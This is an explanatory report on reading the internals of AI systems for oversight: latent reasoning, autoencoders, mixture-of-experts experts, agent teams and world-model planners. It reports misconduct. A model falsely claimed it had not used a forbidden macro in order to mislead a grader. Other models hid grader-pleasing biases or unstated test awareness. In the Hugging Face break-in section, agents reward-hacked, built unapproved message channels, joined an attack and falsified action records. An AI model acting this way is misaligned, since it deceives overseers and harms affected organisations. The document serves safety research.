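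The case studies show what a reader of the final text could miss. In one, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it. The 3 was needed for the calculation but didn't appear in the output. In another, the model held two versions of a sentence at once, one with a two-digit answer and one with a single digit, before settling on the shorter. An overseer could recover both from the drafts if the lab had saved them.

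DiffusionGemma is readable because it builds each vector from token embeddings, which pushes the information towards words. The team warns that later models may be less readable, since a design that passed its raw internal vectors between steps would lack that constraint. The team adds that a large amount of reinforcement learning based only on outcomes could make the vectors much more opaque, even if the design stayed the same.

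### Do readable tokens explain the reasoning?

A list of tokens can show what a model is computing without showing how. COCONUT's vectors contained 30, 40 and 70 but rarely any sign of multiplication or addition, so the researchers had to infer the operations. A hidden motive would be even harder to recover than these operations, because it need not correspond to any one token.

The evidence falls into three levels. At the weakest, a decoded token matches a step that researchers expected, as in most of the COCONUT results. The match could be a coincidence, or the step could be present but unused. Stronger evidence comes from changing something and seeing the predicted effect, as in Wang and Reid's experiments with Ouro and Huginn. The DiffusionGemma test is stronger in another way, because performance held up after researchers removed what the readout couldn't show. Even that test doesn't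 show which calculation turned one set of guesses into the next.

A monitor that reliably detected when a model's answer differed from what its activations indicated was true would be useful to an overseer even if nobody understood the calculation. Paulo and colleagues' experiment with Bob comes closest to this, but its models gave false answers because of a simple trigger the researchers had planted. The studies of Huginn, COCONUT and DiffusionGemma mostly decoded attempts to answer correctly, so they do not show whether the same readouts would reveal information that a model was concealing.

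### Larger models and heavier training

Most of these models are much smaller than frontier models. The looped models have about 1 to 3.5 billion weights, COCONUT ran on models with about a billion or fewer, and DiffusionGemma has 26 billion but uses only about 4 billion per token. COCONUT became harder to decode on the larger of its two base models, but CODI hardly changed, so there is no clear trend with size to extrapolate.

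There is even less evidence about heavy reinforcement learning. The nearest comparison is between Ouro's base models and its reasoning-tuned versions. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* measured how well each loop predicted the next token of the prompt. The base models did best after three or four loops, whereas the reasoning-tuned models usually did best after one or two. The larger reasoning-tuned model's prediction error was 22% higher after the sixth loop than after the first. These results show that later training can change what a loop-by-loop readout means, but they don't prove that the tuning made the states opaque, because Ouro normally runs only four loops and predicting a prompt is not the same as reasoning.

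This readability could also fade. Training keeps Huginn's and Ouro's states decodable by requiring predictions after different numbers of loops. Later reinforcement learning with a fixed number of loops and a reward only for the final answer would remove that pressure. The states might stay readable because of the earlier training, as the written chain of thought largely has, or they might gradually become harder to decode.

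A lab could keep training on the original prediction task during reinforcement learning, though this would guarantee only that the states still predicted tokens. To measure how much readability was lost, it could also save copies of a looped model throughout reinforcement learning, plant the kind of false answers Paulo and colleagues used in each copy, and test whether probes on the intermediate loops still recovered the truth.

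## Transformers and mixture-of-experts models: what can be read inside them

Researchers built most of the tools in the previous section for ordinary transformers and only later tried them on other designs, so it is hard to tell how much of the transformer's readability comes from its design rather than from years of study. A lab considering a new architecture needs to know this, because researchers could study the new architecture just as thoroughly but could not restore an advantage that depended on the transformer's design.

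### What the design makes easier

The residual stream probably helps most. Because it is a running total, the final vector is a sum of contributions from every earlier part. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call this the key property behind attribution methods, which divide the credit for an output among the parts of a model. One such method estimates how much a part that adds the vector $v$ raises the score of a token $t$:

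$$A_{v \to t} \approx \text{LN}(v) \cdot w_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the direction the model uses to score that token, and LN is a linear approximation of the model's final rescaling step. A researcher can calculate this number for each part and rank the results to find out which parts made a model continue "address the elephant in the" with "room". The method counts only direct effects, so it leaves out parts that only pass information to later parts.

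Each attention layer also divides into several heads. Each head has its own pattern of which earlier tokens to draw on, and the heads' outputs are added together too. One well-known kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", a 2022 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, explored the idea that these heads are the main way models learn from examples in a prompt.

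A fixed number of layers helps because each layer runs once per token, so a tool can use one translation per layer. The J++ lens, an improved version of the Jacobian lens, does this. In preliminary tests, it revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). In a looped model, the same layer may need a different translation on each pass.

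None of these features is exclusive to transformers. Mamba and RWKV, for example, also have a residual stream. A lab comparing architectures should therefore check which of these features a new design has, whether or not it is a transformer.

### Many concepts in overlapping directions

The usual explanation for why models are hard to read is superposition, which means that they represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions. A vector of 8,192 numbers has room for only 8,192 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or roughly 1%, and a model can tolerate that much overlap if only a few concepts are active at once. Superposition would explain why one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and why a list of neurons doesn't work as a list of concepts.

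Nick Cammarata of Goodfire helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. In the best-known example, a car detector in the image model InceptionV1 seemed to be spread across neurons for dogs. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that nothing later in the network uses that combination. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after Cammarata added ordinary architectural improvements without changing the model's size or training data.

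The essay also reports preliminary audits of a language model, Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 90% of these sides had one main function, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable, by the project's most generous measure.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. The InceptionV1 result is still unusually relevant because it comes from a comparison that changed the design while holding size and data fixed. Engineers introduced those improvements to help deep networks learn, and readability was a side effect. If the same holds for language models, labs may already be making their models easier or harder to read without checking.

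### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Researchers who accept superposition usually try to undo it with a sparse autoencoder. They run a large amount of text through the model and save the vectors from one layer. They then train a small second network to turn each vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and to rebuild the vector from that list:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

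TopK keeps only the largest few entries, and training minimizes the error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Because so few entries can be active at once, each tends to take on a single recurring meaning. Researchers call these entries features. A person or a language model labels each feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used autoencoders with 131,072 features for gpt-oss-20b, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, and allowed 64 or 128 features to be active per token.

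The reconstruction is never perfect. In the worst of the gpt-oss layers, the autoencoder missed about a fifth of the variation in the vectors. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Better autoencoders have probably narrowed the gap, but researchers who look only at features still miss whatever the autoencoder leaves out.

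Circuit tracing links features into an explanation of one answer. Researchers record which features are active, then estimate each one's effect on the output, roughly by multiplying its activation by the output's sensitivity to small changes in that activation. They estimate the features' effects on one another in the same way, which produces an attribution graph, a network of arrows running from the prompt to the answer. They then remove the weak arrows and test the others by suppressing a feature to see whether the answer changes.

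In Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, traced the answer through the model's features. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the question, before it used the tool. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result but had a weaker effect on the final answer. This suggests that the model relied on an answer it had already worked out, and an overseer couldn't have learned that from the reply. But the trace explains only one reply, and the researchers already had a hypothesis to check, which they had got from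 another tool.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder translates a model's activations into sentences. It consists of two language models. The first, a copy of the model under study, receives one of that model's internal vectors in place of a word and writes a short description. The second, a copy of the model's earlier layers, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. If $h$ is the original vector, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average vector, the score is

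$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Both models start by learning from summaries that another Claude model wrote, because without this step the first one writes nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for descriptions that help the second model rebuild the vector. The score begins at about 0.3 to 0.4 and reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

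This training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the two models could have developed a private code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions have already helped with real investigations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Its descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. This led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its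 code claiming that it hadn't. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model never wrote about doing so.

The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without saying so. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, but the measure gave plausible results. It flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. When the researchers made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven.

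In a harder test, researchers used a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in its graders and to hide that it was doing so. An automated investigator with a natural language autoencoder could find the underlying cause without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, which was one of the biases, but not the general aim of pleasing graders. The result also depended on the layer examined, as autoencoders trained on a later layer found individual biases but missed the broader aim.

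The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a passage about a Korean dynasty included a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes are more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that don't. The rate of false claims hardly changed during training. In a test designed to elicit blackmail from Opus 4.6, awareness of being tested appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's written responses. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, and even the descriptions of tokens next to an explicit statement of this awareness showed no sign of it.

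A good score is weak evidence that a description leaves nothing out. At 0.7, 30% of the variation is unexplained, and a hidden aim might account for so little of the vector that omitting it would barely lower the score. The first model could also infer something from the vector that the original model never worked out. Computation also limits the method. Each vector needs a description of about 500 tokens, so describing every step of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. That is around the practical limit, and agents often produce much longer transcripts.

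### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain completely how a model's parts produce its behaviour. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says a complete explanation has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The work is urgent partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

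Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability" (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). So two leading groups turned away from full explanation, even though they were working on the designs that researchers know best. Cammarata draws the opposite lesson. He thinks full explanation looked hopeless partly because researchers studied substitutes for the network instead of its own neurons. His larger audits could show that full explanation is feasible, but a lab choosing an architecture today shouldn't assume that anyone can fully explain a frontier transformer.

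The change also makes the transformer's structure less important. Circuit tracing depends on following information through a known sequence of parts, while a natural language autoencoder needs a vector from a consistent place in the model and a copy of the model that can learn to describe that vector. The autoencoder could therefore probably work on other designs with such a place.

### Are experts readable units?

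If each expert in a mixture-of-experts model had a single function, an overseer could tell what the model was doing from the list of experts it used, without an autoencoder.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Herbst, Wermter and Lee, who compared experts with ordinary feed-forward networks in 12 models. For each of 58 concepts, they looked for the single neuron that best detected it. Neurons inside experts did better than those in ordinary networks, and often almost as well as groups of neurons. On this measure, a mixture-of-experts model using 1 billion weights per token beat an ordinary model from the same family using 7 billion. Models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token also had neurons that matched individual concepts more cleanly. But the method gave experts an advantage. They tested each expert only on tokens the router had already sent there, and they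 searched every expert for the best neuron, which gave experts more chances of a lucky match.

A language model then labeled whole experts from the passages where each had its largest effect. One expert, for example, closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A second model used the labels to predict which passages activated each expert, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.8 for most experts.

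Lasy and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and grouped them by meaning. An expert with one subject would have all 20 features in one group, while random features would fall into about 17 groups. In the layers they examined, the average was about 11 groups for both gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, another open model. Some experts combined unrelated subjects, such as one that responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

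Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. If a share $p$ of the test passages really activate an expert, a scorer that answers "yes" every time gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of both kinds of passage, so this useless scorer would get 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15% positive passages, so it would get only 0.26. On the Lasy test, Herbst's method scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE. Lasy's method, which describes an expert through many separate features, scored 0.49 and 0.60, respectively.

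Herbst and colleagues also wrote new prompts to match their labels for 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors to the expected word. But OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. The labels seem to predict some of what an expert does, but an overseer who relied on a label like "closes LaTeX brackets" could miss much of the rest.

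There are good reasons for experts to mix subjects. Topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering. Developers also usually train the router to spread work evenly, so if a small batch of text is mostly about medicine, the router has to send medical tokens to many experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) gives a more basic explanation. The router applies a linear calculation to a token's vector, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts. To understand what an expert specialises in, researchers would first have to understand how the model arranges those vectors, which is an open problem in ordinary transformers too. Cammarata also finds ordinary and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar at the level of neurons.

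### What routing adds, and what it complicates

Even if experts serve mixed functions, an overseer may learn something from the router's choices. Wang and colleagues found that router confidence fell when they shuffled or reversed the words in a text, so a drop could warn an overseer of unusual input. Scrambled text is a crude test, however, and a harmful request in fluent English might not cause any drop. Security researchers have also shown that routing patterns can leak information about what a user asked, which is a privacy problem but confirms that the patterns contain information about content.

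A routing log is hard to interpret, partly because so many combinations of experts are possible. In gpt-oss-20b, the router picks four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, which allows 35,960 combinations per layer. A chosen expert may also contribute little because its output can be close to zero, so Herbst and colleagues measured how far each expert moved the residual stream. Routing can also change between processing a prompt and generating the answer. Wang and colleagues found that prompts with different meanings could use nearly the same experts while the model processed them, then different ones once it began generating answers.

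Routing makes some existing tools harder to use. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) notes that many methods for locating knowledge in ordinary models, including circuit analysis, don't adapt easily to mixture-of-experts models. One likely reason is that circuit tracing estimates the effect of a small change, but a small change either leaves the same experts running or abruptly switches to a different one. The estimate can't show what an unused expert would have done. Editing an early layer may also change which experts run later, so researchers can't easily separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the new route.

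### Confining a capability to a removable part

Other researchers have tried to choose in advance where a model will store a particular ability. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced a method for this. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. In gradient routing, developers label some examples, such as texts on virology, and let those examples change only a reserved part of the network, which they can delete after training.

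The method can work even if developers fail to label some of the relevant texts. Once the reserved part has learned about viruses, it also helps to predict the unlabelled virology texts, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. Cloud and colleagues showed this kind of effect in small models. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied a variant to a model with 254 million weights and removed much of its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took about seven times as many training steps as restoring it after a standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

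Finding the expert responsible for such an ability after training is less dependable, although experts seem a natural place to look. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which switching off a few experts could turn a model's safety refusals on or off, and other work that removed half of a model's experts while preserving most of its coding ability. But each expert does many jobs, so removing one could damage unrelated abilities and leave part of the targeted ability intact. Assigning jobs during training avoids some of these problems, which is why Watts and Sokol want labelled parts from the start.

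Removing part of a model addresses a narrower problem than reading its reasoning. It can limit what the model knows about viruses, but deception would probably be harder to remove, because developers can't label examples of it as easily as examples of virology, and a model might deceive someone using ordinary knowledge. Researchers would also have to show that the separation still works at frontier scale, where a model has more opportunity to rebuild a missing ability from related knowledge.

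### A shared target and its risks

Studying similar models lets researchers build on and check one another's work. Lasy and colleagues used published autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b and could run Herbst's method on OLMoE under stricter conditions. Anthropic has released the code for its natural language autoencoders, along with trained versions for popular open models. A lab with a secret and unusual architecture would have to do more of this work itself, and outsiders would find it harder to check the results.

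Researchers may end up with tools that fit only the design they started with. Mixture-of-experts models are a mild test because they change only the feed-forward part of the transformer and keep the residual stream, yet they already complicate circuit analysis. Tools that read a vector from a fixed place in the model have transferred better. This suggests that if a new design kept such a place, researchers would lose some of the head start they have with transformers but could recover much of it. If a design spread its reasoning over a varying number of steps, or kept it in a state that no existing tool reads, further study might not make up the loss.

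Focusing research on a shared target can also discourage labs from adopting designs that would be easier to interpret. Lasy and colleagues cite research in which routing became more interpretable as the number of experts grew far beyond what current models use. A lab that tried such a design would start with fewer tools for inspecting it, and might wrongly judge it harder to inspect than the transformer it was meant to replace.

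## Agents and world-model planners: systems with separate parts

Lenses, probes and autoencoders all try to recover what happens inside one network. An overseer might avoid some of that work by dividing a system into parts and reading what passes between them, which is mostly text in an agent and the world model's predictions in a planner. How much this helps depends on whether the important decisions are visible in what passes between the parts or happen inside one of them.

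### The 2023 case for language agents

Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that building agents out of language models was an unusually safe route to powerful AI. Such an agent splits a task into steps that people can understand, and its parts exchange results that people can read. Good scaffolding can also make up for a weaker model, which Christiano thought was less likely to deceive its overseers. He therefore expected a system of a given ability to be safer if more of that ability came from scaffolding and less from model size. The argument did not extend to agents trained end to end on results. Christiano guessed that such training would add little, but critics replied that labs would do a great deal of it.

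*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, made a more detailed case the same year. A language agent in their sense keeps files of ordinary sentences that serve as its beliefs, goals, plans and observations. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents run on a language model. One resident, Sam Moore, starts the day with the goal of running in a local election. The software saves Sam's observations as sentences and uses the model to select the memories that matter and to write and revise a plan for the day. Anyone can read the plan in the file to find out why Sam keeps talking to the neighbours.

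Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the network writing the plan stays opaque. They compare it to a person, whose neurons nobody can read but whose reasons other people can usually understand. They also think that stating goals in plain language avoids a common failure of training. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the red brick over. A language agent told to put the red brick on the blue one would recognize that flipping it doesn't count.

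One worry is that the model might have its own aims and write misleading plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model its answers are driving an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. Its weights also stay the same while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by saving notes in the agent's memory, where people could find them. They start from an estimate of about 10% for the chance that advanced AI, once built, leads to a catastrophic loss of human control. With modest reductions for language agents, the figure falls to 1.9%, and with large ones, to 0.05%. They chose the sizes of those reductions to illustrate the argument, so the results are only as reliable as the premise that the text files contain the real plan. Kirk-Giannini later stressed to a critic that the claim concerns loss of control, not deliberate misuse by people.

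### What the agents wrote during the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 severely tested these arguments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 found an unapproved way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

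The agents' reasoning helped explain why. Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in how the scorer worked, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping the other agents. Most of them already had the right answer, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but they kept going because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. An investigator who saw only their actions might have concluded that they were simply stealing answers.

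Agents also often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped at the thought of doing unauthorised harm, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. To understand why it continued, an overseer would need both the other agent's message and the first agent's reasoning before and after receiving it.

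These findings undercut parts of the 2023 case. Christiano had thought that language agents might reach human-level usefulness before anyone saw serious reward hacking, but OpenAI identifies reward hacking as a primary driver of the break-in. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were right that an agent would understand a plain-language instruction. These agents' instructions made clear which kind of solution was acceptable, but the agents tried to get around this restriction even as they discussed it at length. We also can no longer assume that the underlying model doesn't know it is running an agent, because labs now train models for that role and the models in this case reasoned in detail about how a scorer would judge them.

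The evidence gave more support to the claim about memory. The agents had to leave information somewhere to work together for several days, and investigators could trace many of the messages to the agents that wrote and read them. But the designers had not planned for that channel, so an overseer who read only the approved channels would have missed more than 70,000 messages and files.

The written reasoning was also more dependable than the record of actions in one respect. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified action records, but the agents did not seem to try to alter their written reasoning. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. The agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, however, so their openness is weak evidence about what an agent would write if it were trying to fool people.

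Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work, had little time to check how it had classified motives, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Even when people can read a text, they may mostly see another model's summary of it.

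Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning at the time, but OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so the estimate shows that the reasoning text contained enough warning, but is weaker evidence that monitors designed beforehand would have caught it. Staff had less excuse for failing to act on several earlier warning signs, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By OpenAI's own account, one team had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May.

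OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning from training and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a run that contributed to the main model involved. This gives its engineers a problem to fix in training that a record of the break-in alone would not have revealed.

Another result supports Christiano's interest in scaffolds. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that running the model with the public ChatGPT product's scaffold and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The weights were the same, so the reduction came from parts of the system that engineers can read and edit.

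### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

The Hugging Face agents were breaking the rules, but teams can also become less safe when every agent does its assigned job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents and teams on the same tasks, using the same model for both. The agents in a team had separate contexts and could exchange only messages and files.

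In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, or at least $1,080 per patient across the whole group. The agents could not meet both goals, so the test showed how each arrangement balanced safety against cost.

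Each team had a project manager, which divided the work, and eight coders, which each wrote one part. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The ranking was different on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a model's ability nor its safety when working alone predicts how a team of its copies will behave.

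Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

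Adding communication did not reliably help. Having agents review one another's work did not bring teams back to the single agent's level, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one coder became the safety lead, who was responsible for the finished product and could change any file. The specification seems to have made the other coders more cautious, while the lead made sure somebody tested the result.

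The study used only Claude models, and a language model labelled the behaviours in the transcripts. Still, it identifies a problem that legible messages don't solve. An overseer who read one coder's transcript might find an agent doing what the manager had asked. The failure was that nobody checked the team's combined work, and an overseer can notice that omission only by knowing what the team should have done. The remedy was organisational and needed no change to the model.

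### When agents share vectors instead of text

The investigation and the team study both depended on text passing between agents. Researchers are developing ways for agents to communicate without text. One agent can pass another its KV cache, the two sets of numbers (keys and values) that attention stores for each token, and the second agent continues from there.

*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a chain of four agents that run on the same model. The first three reason in vectors and never write anything. Each adds to a shared memory:

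$$M_i = M_{i-1} \oplus M_{i,\text{prefill}} \oplus M_{i,\text{reasoning}}$$

Here $M_{i-1}$ is the memory from earlier agents, the "prefill" part comes from reading the new agent's prompt, the "reasoning" part comes from its latent steps, and $\oplus$ joins them end to end. Only the fourth agent produces text, so an overseer would see the original task and the final answer but no written record of how the first three agents had planned or criticised that answer.

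Sharing caches is attractive because it can make systems faster and more accurate. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) reports that a second model could start answering up to 12.2 times sooner with a shared cache than with a text message. Its accuracy was up to 8.6 percentage points higher than that of a single model, but this comparison doesn't show whether sharing caches is more accurate than sending text. In one setting tested in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), the paper's method of sharing caches did better than text messages in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and model pairs. A survey, *The Latent Space* (2026), presents exchanging internal states without decoding them as an advantage, because text discards some of what the sender has computed.

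An overseer loses most when the cache includes latent reasoning, because saved text is then not enough to recreate it directly. Saving the cache itself is expensive. A model with 60 layers that stores keys and values for eight heads of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number, needs

$$2 \times 60 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 245{,}760 \text{ bytes}$$

for each token. A message of a thousand tokens would take about 246 megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes as text. An investigator would also need a decoder made for that model.

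Redwood Research points out that agents could share parts of their caches in worrying ways while adding little to opaque serial depth, so measuring depth may not reveal the sharing. Redwood therefore wants companies to disclose separately whether their agents exchange latents, store shared memories as latents or receive one another's caches.

A lab could try to keep such messages readable. *Draft-KV* (2026) trains latent messages so that software can reconstruct text from them before the receiver uses them for a task. It also tests whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which cache it gets, since a receiver could improve for reasons unrelated to the message. But the message may contain more than the reconstructed text. As in the DiffusionGemma test, an overseer would want evidence that the receiver does equally well with only the readable part. If it does, the lab could send the text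 instead.

### LeCun's planner and its guardrails

Planners divide the work differently. In the 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a system that works out what its actions would lead to before it takes them. A perception module turns camera images or other input into a description of the current state. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores those states. The actor then adjusts its proposal to lower the total cost:

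$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = W(s_t, a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is an action, $s_t$ a state, $W$ the world model and $C$ the cost. The system carries out the first action or two, looks again and makes a new plan. A further module, the configurator, adjusts the others to suit the task.

The cost has two parts. Designers write the first, the intrinsic cost, and training cannot change it. The second, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so the system can account for consequences beyond the end of its plan. LeCun has since argued that designers can add guardrails as extra cost terms. The warehouse robot could have one term for dropping a box and a much larger one for moving its arm near a person. LeCun's planner would have to check these guardrails every time it made a plan, whereas a language model learns to avoid harm from examples and may fail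 on an unfamiliar prompt.

An engineer can read the formula for the guardrail, but its inputs are harder to interpret. LeCun wants the world model to predict abstract vectors instead of images, because predicting every pixel wastes effort on irrelevant detail. Software must then infer from a predicted vector whether a person is near the arm. If it misses the person, the guardrail assigns a low cost to a dangerous action. Because the actor searches for actions with low predicted cost, it may favor the actions where these errors occur.

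The paper also describes a faster mode, in which a learned policy goes straight from perception to action, as a practised driver does. The system can train that policy to imitate its own plans. Acting without planning saves computation, but it leaves no list of rejected alternatives.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, implemented part of the design. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot data, and robot arms used it to pick up and move objects in labs that were not in its training data. A person set the goal with a picture, which is easy to inspect. The planner's only objective was to minimize the distance between the predicted vectors and the vectors for that picture, so this tested planning but not guardrails. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to develop world models.

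### Scientist AI: a predictor without an actor

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would remove the actor. Their 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a Scientist AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Its world model generates theories about the data it has seen. A second part, the inference machine, answers questions by weighing the theories:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{T} P(y \mid x, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

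Here $D$ is the data, $T$ a theory, $x$ a question and $y$ a possible answer.

The system could be used as a guardrail for a separate agent. Suppose the agent proposes an action that looks safe on the leading theory, but a theory with a 5% chance of being true gives it an 80% chance of causing harm. The second theory alone adds 4 percentage points to the estimated risk, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action. Unlike LeCun's planner as described above, which uses one prediction of what will happen, this system is meant to keep track of explanations that haven't yet been ruled out.

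Bengio and colleagues want the theories to be statements that people can examine. But no computer can add up every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum. An overseer could read a theory and still not know whether the network had weighed it properly. Even without the actor, the predictor could still have goals, since training could favour predictions that influence what people do. Bengio and colleagues discuss this risk and propose training methods intended to avoid it.

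The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no full-scale system. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build one. The strongest public models of 2026 are still language models, so a lab choosing a frontier design today can't treat LeCun's or Bengio's proposal as a tested substitute.

### What researchers have found inside learned planners

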